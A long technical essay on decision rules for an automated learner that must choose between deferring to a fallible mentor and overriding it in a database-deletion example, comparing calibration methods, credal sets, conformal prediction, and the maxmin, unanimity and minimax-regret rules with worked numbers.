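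The invented record shows a weakness of using one shift for all cases. With α = 0.15, which is close to the value for a 95% confidence interval, t can range from about −0.17 to 0.14. A report of 0.93 then becomes an interval from 0.918 to 0.939, which again excludes 0.80. As with temperature scaling, the 40 reports of 0.93 have too little influence on the fit. The designer would need to set α to about 0.00002 to lower the bottom of the interval to just 0.90. The method also assumes that the training data still describe the cases the learner meets, so its interval has no guarantee if those cases change.

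### Counting held-out cases

A *confidence interval* comes directly from outcomes. The designer holds some cases out of training, selects those with forecasts similar to the new one, and counts how often the mentor was wrong. The interval given earlier for reports of 0.93, from about 0.65 to just under 0.90, is an example. It assumes that the cases are independent and the new case comes from the same distribution. It also covers only the average frequency in the group, not the probability in each case.

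The earlier figures of 29 cases for a threshold of 0.9 and 299 for 0.99 apply to a test with no wrong overrides. If the learner's overrides are right at a rate r, then n independent overrides are all right with probability rⁿ. Such a test therefore rules out rates below 0.9 with 95% confidence once 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05. This requires n to be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.9, or 28.4, which rounds up to 29. For a rate of 0.99, the same formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

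Any wrong override in the test raises these numbers.

| Wrong overrides in the test | Cases needed to certify 90% | Cases needed to certify 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The designer has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the calculation. The cases also have to be ones in which the learner would override. The learner reports 0.93 in 4% of the cases in the invented record, so the designer would have to go through about 725 cases to find 29 such cases and nearly 7,500 to find 299.

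A learner that should pass will often fail. If it is right in 93% of its overrides, it has only a 12% chance of making 29 overrides without a mistake. A designer who wants a good learner to pass reliably needs a much larger test than the minimum.

The figures of 29 and 299 hold only for cases that come from the same source as the test cases. Suppose a learner is right in 92% of its overrides on familiar databases. At a new company, a fifth of its overrides concern an unfamiliar type, where it is right only half the time. Its overall rate falls to 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.84. The old records could not be used to predict this drop because they contained no databases of that type. The figures are also unreliable when cases share a cause. If 29 databases all belong to one abandoned project, they are closer to one observation than to 29.

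### The spread of an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their lowest and highest outputs form an interval. For example, if five networks put the probability that the mentor is wrong at 0.88, 0.91, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.96, the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.96. Unlike a count of held-out cases, an ensemble gives each new input its own interval without needing outcomes for similar inputs.

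The interval comes with a guarantee only about the output of another network trained in the same way, and the true probability may lie outside the interval. If the networks differ only in their random starting points, the output of one more network has a 2/(M + 1) chance of falling outside the range of the M existing outputs. That chance is one in three for five networks and 18% for ten.

Each network's output equals the true probability plus an error b that all the networks share and an individual error e. Subtracting one output from another cancels b and leaves only the difference between the individual errors, so agreement among the networks cannot show that b is small. For example, if every database in the training data that had been idle for six months was useless, all the networks may learn that idle databases are safe to delete. They may then all be confident that it is safe to delete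 a tax database that the company opens once a year.

Networks with the same training data and design are likely to share such errors. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites work by Kirsch suggesting that the problem is worse in large models, where an ensemble can behave as if it had far fewer members.

Testing whether credal sets contain the true probabilities requires data for which those probabilities are at least roughly known. For *probly*, a software package and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used images that several people had labelled, and treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. *Coverage* is the proportion of images for which these shares lie inside the predicted intervals. The table gives the coverage of three methods, each using ten networks, with the average interval width in brackets.

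| Method | Mouse bone | MRI quality | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal ensembling | 0.04 (0.12) | 0.27 (0.13) | 0.31 (0.12) |
| Credal wrapper | 0.03 (0.14) | 0.23 (0.13) | 0.30 (0.12) |
| Ensemble based on relative likelihood | 0.05 (0.16) | 0.83 (0.67) | 0.08 (0.09) |

Only one method achieved high coverage on any of the datasets, and it did so with intervals that spanned two thirds of the possible range. Intervals that wide would seldom help a learner decide whether to override its mentor.

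These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Coverage counts a near miss as a failure, and the mouse bone images have about 15 labels each on average, which gives only a rough estimate of the true probabilities. If all 15 people agree, the estimate is exactly 0 or 1, which a network's output can approach but not normally reach. The MRI dataset has only 310 images, of which the researchers kept about a fifth for testing. Still, intervals that contain the target for 3% to 31% of images are a poor basis for a guarantee.

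Ensembles may still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The same benchmark used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and paired familiar images with images of things absent from it. Credal ensembles gave the unfamiliar image the higher uncertainty in about 80% of pairs when the two kinds of image were similar, and in about 83% when they were very different. A single ordinary network scored 78% in both tests. The single-network method based on relative likelihood did worse, at 64% and 68%. So an ensemble's interval tends to widen under distribution shift, but a learner can't rely on this in any particular case.

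A network can also output the two ends of an interval directly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes ensembles of such *credal networks*, which had lower calibration error than ordinary ensembles and were better at detecting unfamiliar data. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to reproduce an ensemble's intervals, which takes less computation. But in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), which proposes a competing method, a credal network produced intervals so narrow that they were nearly single probabilities, and their coverage was low. In the ImageNet test, credal networks were slightly worse than a single ordinary network at spotting unfamiliar images.

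### Conformal prediction gives sets of outcomes

*Conformal prediction* has a guarantee that requires few assumptions, but its sets contain outcomes, such as "mentor wrong" and "mentor right", instead of probabilities. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) use it in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* to decide when a model should pass a case to a human expert.

The procedure scores each past case by how low a probability the model gave the true outcome, for example by taking one minus that probability. For a 90% guarantee, it finds a cutoff such that at least 90% of the scores are at or below it, with a small correction for the number of cases. In a new case, it keeps every outcome whose score is within the cutoff. The resulting set contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%, as long as the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.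 The model's prediction is used if only one outcome remains, and an expert decides if several do.

In the invented record, the cutoff is 0.70, so the set keeps every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30. A report of 0.93 leaves only "mentor wrong", a report of 0.10 leaves only "mentor right", and the other reports leave both. The sets contain the true outcome in 948 of the 1,000 cases, more than the guarantee requires. That rate is high partly because 560 of the sets contain both outcomes and so can't be wrong. In the 40 cases where only "mentor wrong" is left, the mentor is wrong just 32 times, or 80%. A learner that overrode in those cases would fall short of its 90% threshold, although Bary and colleagues treat a set with one outcome as strong evidence that the model is reliable.

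The same gap appears in real data. The *probly* benchmark tested four conformal methods on the three image datasets with a target of 90%. On average the sets contained the true label in 86% to 92% of cases, depending on the method and dataset. But only 61% to 81% of images had a set that included at least 90% of the labels people had given that image.

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) adapts the procedure to produce sets of probability distributions that are guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen rate. This is closer to what a learner needs, but it requires training cases with known probabilities, for example from the votes of many annotators. Each database has only one outcome, which is whether anybody turns out to need it. Both versions also lose their guarantee under distribution shift, because old and new cases are no longer exchangeable.

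For the same report of 0.93, these methods can give very different results.

| Method | Result from the invented record | Does its guarantee survive a shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Band, using expected calibration error | 0.914 to 0.946 | No |
| Band, using maximum calibration error | 0.80 to 1 | Only if the error grows no larger |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.15 | 0.918 to 0.939 | No |
| Held-out cases, 95% confidence | 0.65 to just under 0.90 | No |
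| Conformal prediction, 90% | "Mentor wrong" | No |

Two of the intervals lie entirely above 0.9 and one lies entirely below it. Only two include the observed frequency of 0.80, and both come from methods that examine the reports of 0.93 separately. A designer who chose the method with the narrowest interval would get one that excludes 0.80.

### When a set of probabilities is calibrated

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a credal set as *valid* if it contains the true distribution for the case in question. Nobody can check this directly for a case that happens only once, so Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test a weaker property in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*. They call an ensemble calibrated if some mixture of its members' forecasts is calibrated, where the mixture can vary from case to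 case.

Every valid set is calibrated, but a set can be calibrated without being valid. Suppose a learner gives the interval from 0.85 to 0.95 in many cases. In half of them the mentor is certain to be wrong, and in the other half it is wrong with probability 0.80. The mentor is wrong in 90% of cases overall, so a constant forecast of 0.90, which lies inside the interval, is perfectly calibrated. But the interval doesn't contain the true probability in any of the cases.

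The test uses one set of data to find the best-calibrated mixture and another to measure its calibration error. It then draws artificial outcomes from the mixture's forecasts to see how large the error would be by chance. The test rejects the ensemble if the measured error is larger than nearly all of the errors computed from the artificial outcomes. On two standard image collections, Jürgens and colleagues found that the test rejected more often on the collection with 100 classes than on the one with 10, and that the results depended heavily on how they measured calibration error.

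Passing such a test is weak evidence when there are few cases. Suppose the ensemble interval from 0.88 to 0.96 applied to all 40 reports of 0.93, where the observed frequency was 0.80. If the true frequency were 0.88, eight or more errors would still occur about one time in ten, so a test at the usual 5% level would not reject the interval.

A set can also be calibrated simply because it is very wide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) points out that the set of all distributions is always calibrated. Researchers therefore report width as well as coverage, but *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that both measures depend only on the set, not on the decision. If the threshold for overriding is 0.9, an interval from 0.40 to 0.60 lies entirely below it, so the learner should defer. An interval from 0.88 to 0.92 is only a fifth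 as wide, but it contains the threshold and so doesn't determine whether the learner should defer.

Fröhlich and Williamson judge forecasts by the actions they recommend and find that the best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated. They assume that cases come from several groups with different probabilities. A forecast's score is the average loss from its recommended actions in the group where that loss is highest. To define calibration, they treat the forecaster as an insurer who charges the highest expected loss that the forecast allows for the recommended action, then pays for the loss that occurs. The forecast is calibrated if these charges exactly cover the average loss in the least favourable group and at least cover it in every other group.

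Two companies with different mixtures of easy and hard cases show how the two goals can separate.

| | Share of hard cases | Mentor wrong, hard cases | Mentor wrong, easy cases | Mentor wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Company B | 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The learner can tell hard cases from easy ones but doesn't know which company it is working for. All the probabilities are below 0.9, so it should always keep the database, and the worst average loss is 0.41, at company A. A forecast of 0.50 for hard cases and 0.05 for easy ones always leads the learner to keep the database, so no forecast can score better. But at company B this forecast implies an average loss of 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, and the actual average loss is 0.34.

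Replacing 0.05 with the interval from 0.05 to 0.30 fixes this. The insurer now charges 0.30 in easy cases, which exactly covers the average loss of 0.34 at company B and more than covers the loss at company A. The learner's actions, and therefore its score, stay the same.

Sometimes, though, the wider forecast leads to worse actions. Fröhlich and Williamson used US census survey data to predict whether people had jobs, with the 50 states as groups. They trained a separate model for each state and used all 50 forecasts as a set. The set hardly ever understated the loss, while the single forecasts they compared it with often did. But the set had the worst score at three of the four decision thresholds. At a threshold of 0.3, its worst average loss was 0.127, compared with 0.105 for the best single forecast. The experiment was meant as an illustration and used simple models, but it shows that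 a learner with a trustworthy interval can still choose badly, depending on the rule it uses to turn the interval into an action.

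## Choosing by the worst case in the set

A learner with an interval of probabilities can judge each option by the least favourable probability in it. Under *maxmin expected utility*, the learner finds each option's lowest expected utility over the credal set, then picks the option whose minimum is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard foundation and used it to explain Ellsberg's two urns. Suppose someone thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the unknown urn are red. A $100 bet on either colour from that urn has a worst-case expected value of $40. The same bet on the known urn has an expected value of $50, so this person prefers the known urn for both colours.

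### What the axioms say

Gilboa and Schmeidler work out which conditions make a person's preferences between options fit the rule. Most of the conditions are standard. They require that the person can rank every pair of options, that the rankings are transitive and have no sudden jumps, and that an option that is at least as good as another whatever happens is at least as good overall.

Expected utility requires *independence*, which means that someone who prefers option f to option g must also prefer a lottery between f and any third option h to the same lottery between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same payoff whatever happens, and call this weaker condition *certainty independence*. They add *uncertainty aversion*, which means that someone indifferent between two options never considers a lottery between them worse than either.

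Suppose bet f pays one unit if the mentor is wrong, bet g pays one unit if the mentor is right, and a learner with no useful information is indifferent between them. An even lottery between the two bets has an expected payoff of one half whether the mentor is right or wrong. Full independence requires the learner to be indifferent between f and this lottery too. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) argue in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that the learner can reasonably prefer the lottery, because its expected payoff doesn't depend on the unknown probability that the mentor is wrong. The learner was indifferent between f and g only because it lacked information, so that indifference is a poor basis for deciding how it should rank the lottery. If the probability that the mentor is wrong lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest expected payoff is 0.4 for f and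 for g, but 0.5 for the lottery.

The theorem, published in 1989, states that preferences meet these conditions exactly when they follow the maxmin rule for some utility function and some closed convex set of probabilities. This set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

The theorem supports the rule less strongly than it may appear to. It deduces the set from the person's choices, so it doesn't show that a designer should apply the rule to an interval measured from past cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a second reading, based on Abraham Wald's 1950 work on statistics, in which the set contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. On that reading, the axioms support choosing by the worst case, but the set has to come from outside them. The argument also depends on accepting uncertainty aversion, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that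 some people will reject it.

### The override threshold

Let the probability that the mentor is wrong lie between a and b. In the running case, deferring loses G if the mentor is wrong and nothing otherwise, so its lowest expected payoff is −Gb. Overriding loses L if the mentor is right, so its lowest expected payoff is −L(1 − a). The learner should override if

L(1 − a) < Gb.

Dividing by L + G and rearranging gives

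t*a + (1 − t*)b > t*.

The learner therefore acts as if it had replaced the interval with a weighted average of its two ends, with a weight of t* on the lower end. For a band from v − ε to v + ε, the condition becomes

v > t* + ε(2t* − 1).

With a backup, t* is 0.9, and a band of ε = 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.94. The learner's report of 0.93 becomes an interval from 0.88 to 0.98. The worst-case expected payoff is −0.98 for deferring and 0.12 × (−9) = −1.08 for overriding, so the learner defers and keeps the database. When t* is 0.5, the two mistakes are equally bad and the threshold stays at 0.50.

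The formula holds only while the band stays between 0 and 1. If v + ε would exceed 1, b stops at 1, and the learner overrides only if L(1 − a) is less than G. Even a report of 1 leaves a at 1 − ε, so the learner never overrides if Lε is at least G, or equivalently, if t* is at least 1/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.05, that limit is about 0.952, so the learner never overrides at a baseline threshold of 0.96 or 0.99. To allow overriding at 0.99, the designer would have to reduce ε below 1/99, or about one percentage point.

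When t* is below 0.5, the correction is negative, so doubt makes the learner more willing to override. Suppose the database holds personal data, and keeping it when it is useless loses four units, while deleting it when it is useful loses one. Then t* is 0.2, and the maxmin threshold is 0.17. If the learner correctly reports 0.18, the expected loss is 0.72 for deferring and 0.82 for overriding, so it should defer. But with an interval from 0.13 to 0.23, the maxmin rule overrides, because the worst expected loss is 0.92 for deferring and 0.87 for overriding.

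The rule's decisions also depend on how the designer writes the payoffs. Suppose the designer of the original example records only the payoff of overriding relative to deferring, which is +1 if the mentor is wrong and −9 if it is right. Deferring then has a payoff of 0 either way. G, L and t* haven't changed, so an expected-utility learner would behave as before. But deferring can no longer lead to a loss, so the maxmin threshold rises from 0.94 to 0.95. A learner that reports 0.945 deletes the database under the original payoffs and keeps it under the rewritten ones. The designer therefore has to decide whether keeping a useless database is a real loss or only a missed saving.

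The learner might also choose at random. Suppose it reports 0.93 with ε = 0.05 and overrides with probability 0.1. Its expected loss is then 0.9 whether the mentor is right (0.1 × 9) or wrong (0.9 × 1), which is lower than the worst case of deferring (0.98) or of overriding (1.08). Under the maxmin rule, overriding with probability 1 − t* is better than either definite action whenever t* lies strictly inside the interval. This follows from uncertainty aversion, but few owners would agree to lose a random tenth of their disputed databases. A designer who uses the rule would probably want to forbid random choices, and the thresholds given here assume they are forbidden.

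### Leaving the default only when every probability agrees

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) keeps independence but drops the requirement that a person can rank every pair of options. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, which leaves many pairs unranked. Bewley then adds *inertia*, the assumption that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better in this sense, and this gives the *unanimity rule*.

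If deferring is the default, the learner overrides only when pG − (1 − p)L is positive for every p in the interval. This expression is lowest at a, so a must exceed t*, which makes the threshold t* + ε. The next table gives both rules' thresholds for ε = 0.05.

| Baseline threshold t* | Maxmin | Unanimity, with deferring as the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
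| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.96 | Never overrides | Never overrides |
| 0.99 | Never overrides | Never overrides |

With ε = 0, both rules give t*. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, rules of this kind reduce to expected utility when the set contains one distribution.

As long as the band stays between 0 and 1, the two thresholds differ by 2ε(1 − t*), so they move closer together as overriding becomes more dangerous. The earlier figures of 29 flawless test cases for a threshold of 0.9 and 299 for 0.99 apply to the unanimity rule. If the learner's interval runs from the 95% lower limit up to 1, the maxmin rule requires 26 and 296 flawless cases. For dangerous overrides, the width of the interval matters far more than the choice between these two rules.

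Without a default, comparing options under every distribution often fails to identify a best one. In *Partial Probability* (Voorbraak, 1999), a robot has to recharge in one of two equally distant rooms. It knows that the first room's door is open at least 40% of the time and knows nothing about the second's. Neither room is better under every possible probability, although many people would try the first. The maxmin rule chooses the first room because the robot's chance of getting in is at least 40% there and could be zero at the second.

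The default therefore strongly affects the decision. If overriding were the default, the learner would defer only when b was below t*, and the threshold would be t* − ε, which is 0.85 instead of 0.95 in the running case. Changing the default moves the threshold by ten percentage points, while changing from unanimity to maxmin moves it by one.

Bewley says that inertia is an extra assumption, which is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. One argument for inertia is that, without a status quo, someone who chooses arbitrarily between options they can't rank might switch from one to another and end up back where they started, having paid a little at each step. But this only supports having some default, which could be deleting the database or keeping it.

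### When deferring has a fixed payoff

Gilboa and colleagues connect unanimity and maxmin by giving one person two kinds of preference. Unanimity represents "objectively" rational preferences, those the person could convince others are right. Maxmin represents "subjectively" rational preferences, those nobody could convince the person are wrong.

Two further axioms make both rules use the same set. *Consistency* requires the person's choices to follow every objective preference. *Caution* requires the person to consider an option with a fixed expected payoff at least as good as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good.

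The maxmin and unanimity rules give the same threshold if deferring has the same expected payoff, −c, under every distribution. The lowest expected payoff of deferring is then also −c, so overriding passes either test exactly when its expected payoff is above −c under every distribution. The model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju meets this condition because the human in it is never wrong and asking always lowers the payoff by the same amount. With an error band, either rule would raise its threshold to t* + ε.

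*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) studies Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities instead of text. Porcedda built Sys1Cal-v1, a dataset of 365 true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities are known. When Jev had to choose between "true" and "false", its probabilities were off by 0.236 on average. Much of the error fits a pattern in which Jev leaves out a share of probability for "uncertain" and scales up the rest. Reversing that step reduced the average error to 0.120, but this was measured on the same questions used to fit the correction. A designer can instead keep the "uncertain" share and treat it as the width of a probability interval.

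In Porcedda's example, an agent must act as if a statement is true, act as if it is false, or defer by passing the case to a slower or human procedure. The loss is 100 for a wrong action, 0 for a correct one, and 45 for deferring. Jev gives the statement a probability of 0.632.

| How the agent reads Jev's answer | Loss if it acts as if true | Loss if it acts as if false | Loss if it defers | Choice |
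|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability, 0.632 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Act as if true |
| Corrected probability, 0.400 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | Act as if false |
| Interval from 0.400 to 0.767, worst case | 60.0 | 76.7 | 45 | Defer |

The unanimity rule also defers. Over the interval, the expected loss from acting as if the statement is true runs from 23.3 to 60, and the expected loss from acting as if it is false runs from 40 to 76.7. Both ranges include 45, the expected loss from deferring, so neither action is better than deferring over the whole interval.

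The true probability can fall outside the interval. The interval's lower end is the corrected probability, so it allows for this estimate being too low but not too high. Over the whole dataset, the intervals were 0.292 wide on average, and the true probability lay an average of about 0.07 outside them, counting zero when it was inside.

The example also treats the loss from deferring as certain. Suppose that running the slower procedure incurs a loss of 25 and that it is wrong 20% of the time, which adds an expected loss of 20. The total is still 45. But if its error rate could be anywhere between 10% and 40%, the expected loss from deferring is between 35 and 65. The maxmin rule would now act as if the statement were true, because that option's worst case, 60, is the lowest of the three. The unanimity rule would still defer, because acting is not better under every combination of probabilities.

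### Rules that look beyond the worst case

The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a weight h to each option's worst case and 1 − h to its best:

value = h × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − h) × (highest expected utility).

For a band that stays between 0 and 1, the override threshold is t* + (2h − 1)ε(2t* − 1). Setting h to 1 gives maxmin, and setting it to 0 gives a rule that considers only the best case. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these two extremes under the names Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax. In the running case with ε = 0.05, the threshold ranges from 0.94 at h = 1 to 0.86 at h = 0. At h = 0.5, it is 0.90 however wide the band is, so the learner's doubt has no effect on its decision. Calibration data can help a designer choose ε but not h.

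The *smooth ambiguity model* of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) uses every distribution in the set. It gives each distribution p a weight μ(p), the probability that p is the correct one, and passes each expected utility through a function φ before averaging:

value = Σ μ(p) φ(expected utility under p).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with the average probability. A concave φ gives more influence to the distributions under which the option does badly. Suppose the learner gives equal weight to 0.88 and 0.98, and φ(x) = −e^(−kx), where a larger k means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. With a backup, the learner overrides if k is below about 4.7 and defers if k is higher. The model approaches maxmin gradually as k grows, and many people will find this more reasonable than looking only at the ends of an interval. But a designer who couldn't settle on one probability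 now has to assign a probability to each candidate and choose k.

### Is the rule too pessimistic?

Critics have often called it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case alone. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with an option that gains one unit in every situation except one, in which it loses a tiny amount. If the set contains every distribution, it includes one that assigns probability 1 to the bad situation. The maxmin rule therefore ranks the option below a guaranteed payoff of zero, although the option is better under almost every distribution. Similarly, a learner with an interval from 0 to 1 defers whenever L is greater than G, whatever probability it reports.

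Defenders of the rule reply that the problem is the set. The set in the theorem is whichever one fits a person's choices, and it can be smaller than the set of distributions that the evidence allows. Gilboa and colleagues mention a model in which people apply the rule to only part of the set they are given. With a small set, the rule is only moderately cautious. At ε = 0.02, the threshold in the running case is 0.916, so the learner still overrides at 0.93. It starts to defer only when ε reaches 0.0375.

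If the designer builds the set from data, this reply moves the problem to choosing a confidence level. Suppose the learner made 29 overrides in a test, all correct. At 95% confidence, the interval runs from 0.902 to 1, and the worst expected losses with a backup are 0.88 for overriding and 1 for deferring, so the learner overrides. At 99% confidence, the interval starts at 0.853, the worst expected loss from overriding rises to 1.32, and the learner defers. Neither the axioms nor the data determine which level to use. If the designer adjusts the level until the decisions look sensible, the decisions come from the designer's judgement and the set adds little.

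Some of the pessimism remains even when the set is right. With a report of 0.93 and ε = 0.05, the maxmin rule defers. Deferring is better by 0.20 if the true probability is 0.88, but overriding is better by 0.80 if it is 0.98. The maxmin rule doesn't use these differences, because it compares the payoff of deferring at 0.98 with the payoff of overriding at 0.88, and those probabilities can't both be correct. The unanimity rule compares the options at the same probability, but a possible loss of 0.20 is enough to block a possible gain of 0.80. Minimax regret, covered in the next section, compares the sizes of these shortfalls.

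In the running case, though, an overcautious learner loses at most one unit each time it wrongly keeps a database, while one that wrongly deletes a database loses nine or 99. The objection that the rule is too pessimistic is therefore strongest when the learner faces many cases with moderate stakes, because small losses from needless deference add up. It is weakest when a single wrong override would lose more than years of deference.

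### Is deferring the safe option?

In the running case, the mentor advises keeping the database, which is also the less harmful and more easily reversed action. To see which of these facts makes deferring look safe, suppose instead that the mentor advises deleting a database that has no backup, and the learner thinks the company still needs it. Deferring now loses 99 units if the mentor is wrong, and overriding loses one unit if the mentor is right, so t* is 0.01.

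The learner puts the probability that the mentor is wrong at 0.05, with ε = 0.05, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.10. At 0.05, the expected loss is 4.95 if it defers and 0.95 if it overrides. Under the maxmin rule, the learner compares the worst expected losses, 9.9 for deferring and 1 for overriding, so it overrides and keeps the database. Under the unanimity rule with deferring as the default, it deletes the database, because overriding has the higher expected loss at the lower end of the interval, where the mentor is certain to be right. The unanimity rule was meant to be cautious, but here it leads to an irreversible deletion with about five times the expected loss of overriding at 0.05. The learner would have kept the database under the same rule if the designer had made keeping it the default.

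Treating a fallible mentor's advice as the default therefore needs some other justification. Bewley's status quo doesn't provide one, because it is whatever the person already planned to do. If the learner normally deletes idle databases every month and the mentor steps in to save one, the status quo is to delete it.

Gilboa and colleagues compare the unanimity rule to criminal law, where a court convicts only if it could convince others of the defendant's guilt, and acquits by default. Civil cases are more symmetric and have no obvious default, so the court needs a rule that always produces a decision, as maxmin does. A common defence of the criminal standard is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In the learner's case, L and G already include that kind of asymmetry, so using it again to justify the default would count the same harm twice.

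The learner's bias towards its own answers is not a good justification either, because the designer should already have allowed for that bias in the interval.

A more promising argument is that people often know the mentor's record better than the learner's. In the invented record, the 95% interval for the average loss from always deferring is roughly 0.28 to 0.34 units per case, which is narrow enough to be close to a fixed payoff. But that average covers all cases, and the learner needs to know about the ones in which it wants to override. In the 40 cases with a report of 0.93, the interval from 0.65 to just under 0.90 implies an expected loss of 0.65 to 0.90 from deferring and 0.90 to 3.15 from overriding. The second range is nine times as wide because L is nine times G, so deferring would be the less predictable choice if G were greater than L. The mentor's record may also be a poor guide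 to unfamiliar cases.

The best justification is probably that people are entitled to a reason before someone sets aside their advice. A learner that overrides only when every probability in the set favours it can defend the decision to anyone who accepts the set and the payoffs. A maxmin learner can't always do this, because at a report of 0.945 it deletes the database even though its own set includes probabilities under which that is a mistake. The argument applies to a fallible mentor too, because it depends on who has to justify a decision, not on who is usually right. It is strongest when the mentor owns what is at stake, and weaker when the loss would fall on others, such as customers whose records the mentor wants to delete.

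How much harm this default does depends on the payoffs. At t* = 0.9, it raises the threshold from 0.94 to 0.95, which seems a small sacrifice for decisions that the learner can defend. At t* = 0.01, it led the learner to delete a database that the company may still need. A designer could therefore make deferring the default when a wrong override would do more harm, and make the less harmful action the default when following the advice could do more.

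## Minimising the largest regret under a calibration bound

A learner that takes its probabilities at face value overrides whenever they exceed t*. Before adopting a more complicated rule, a designer should know how much this one can lose if the probabilities are miscalibrated.

The limit from Rossellini and colleagues, which the first section applied to the invented record, is an average loss of

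(L + G) × (expected calibration error).

The regret bound holds because the learner chooses wrongly only if its report v and the true frequency r lie on opposite sides of t*. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that such a mistake loses (L + G)|r − t*| on average. The distance |r − t*| can't exceed the report's error, |r − v|. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the short proof in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, for a small model that passes difficult cases to a larger one.

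If the calibration error is 0.05, the bound is 0.5 units per case when the database has a backup. Without a backup, L is 99 and G is 1, so the bound is 5 units, although the learner can never gain more than one unit by overriding. Overriding can be that much worse than deferring. If the learner always reports slightly more than 0.99 and the mentor is wrong 94% of the time, overriding loses 0.06 × 99 = 5.94 units on average, which is 5 units more than the 0.94 lost by deferring.

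The loss is often much smaller. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster that predicts 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. Its calibration error is 0.2, but someone with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as the truth. Hu and Wu also show that, for any number of actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. With two actions, 2 is the largest value L + G can have on that scale. For the database without a backup, where payoffs span 99 units, their bound would be 9.9 units, so a designer with only two options should use L + G.

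A designer who knows the size and direction of the error doesn't need a robust rule. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that if the true frequency never falls as the report rises, the designer can move the threshold to the report at which the true frequency reaches t*. This works as well as recalibrating the learner. In the invented record, the mentor is wrong in only 80% of cases even at the highest report, so the learner should never override. The problem is harder when the designer knows only an upper bound on the error.

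### The midpoint rule

The *regret* of an option is how much less it pays than the best available option would have paid under the same probability. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, defines it for any set of options:

regret of c at p = (highest expected payoff of any option at p) − (expected payoff of c at p).

*Minimax regret* finds each option's largest regret over the credal set and picks the option for which it is smallest.

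With two options, the rule is simple. The expected gain from overriding, pG − (1 − p)L, equals (L + G)(p − t*). If the probability that the mentor is wrong lies between a and b, with t* somewhere inside, a learner that overrides has its largest regret at a, where it is (L + G)(t* − a). A learner that defers has its largest regret at b, where it is (L + G)(b − t*). Overriding has the smaller of the two if t* − a < b − t*, or

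(a + b)/2 > t*.

The same condition holds if t* lies outside the interval, since one option then has no regret anywhere in the interval. The learner therefore acts as if the midpoint of its interval were the true probability.

With a backup, a report of 0.93 and a band of ε = 0.05 give an interval from 0.88 to 0.98. The largest regret is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 for overriding and 10 × 0.08 = 0.80 for deferring, so the learner overrides and deletes the database. Under the maxmin and unanimity rules, which have thresholds of 0.94 and 0.95, the learner would keep it.

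A symmetric band that stays between 0 and 1 leaves the threshold at t*, however wide it is, because its midpoint is the report. A lopsided band can change the decision. If signs of difficulty lead the designer to extend the band down to 0.80 but leave its top at 0.98, the midpoint falls to 0.89 and the learner defers.

Rewriting the payoffs can't change the decision here, although it could under the maxmin rule. The difference between the options at each probability is the same whether the designer records a useless database as a loss of one unit or as a missed saving.

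*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) applies the same idea to a planner who knows only a range for the average benefit of each of two treatments. The maxmin rule selects the treatment whose range has the higher minimum, while minimax regret selects the one whose range has the higher midpoint.

The midpoint rule also requires less evidence than the unanimity rule. Suppose the learner makes no mistakes in a test of its overrides, and its interval runs from the 95% lower limit up to 1. For a threshold of 0.9, the midpoint rule requires a lower limit above 0.80, which takes 14 flawless cases. For a threshold of 0.99, it requires a lower limit above 0.98, which takes 149. The unanimity rule requires 29 and 299 cases, respectively.

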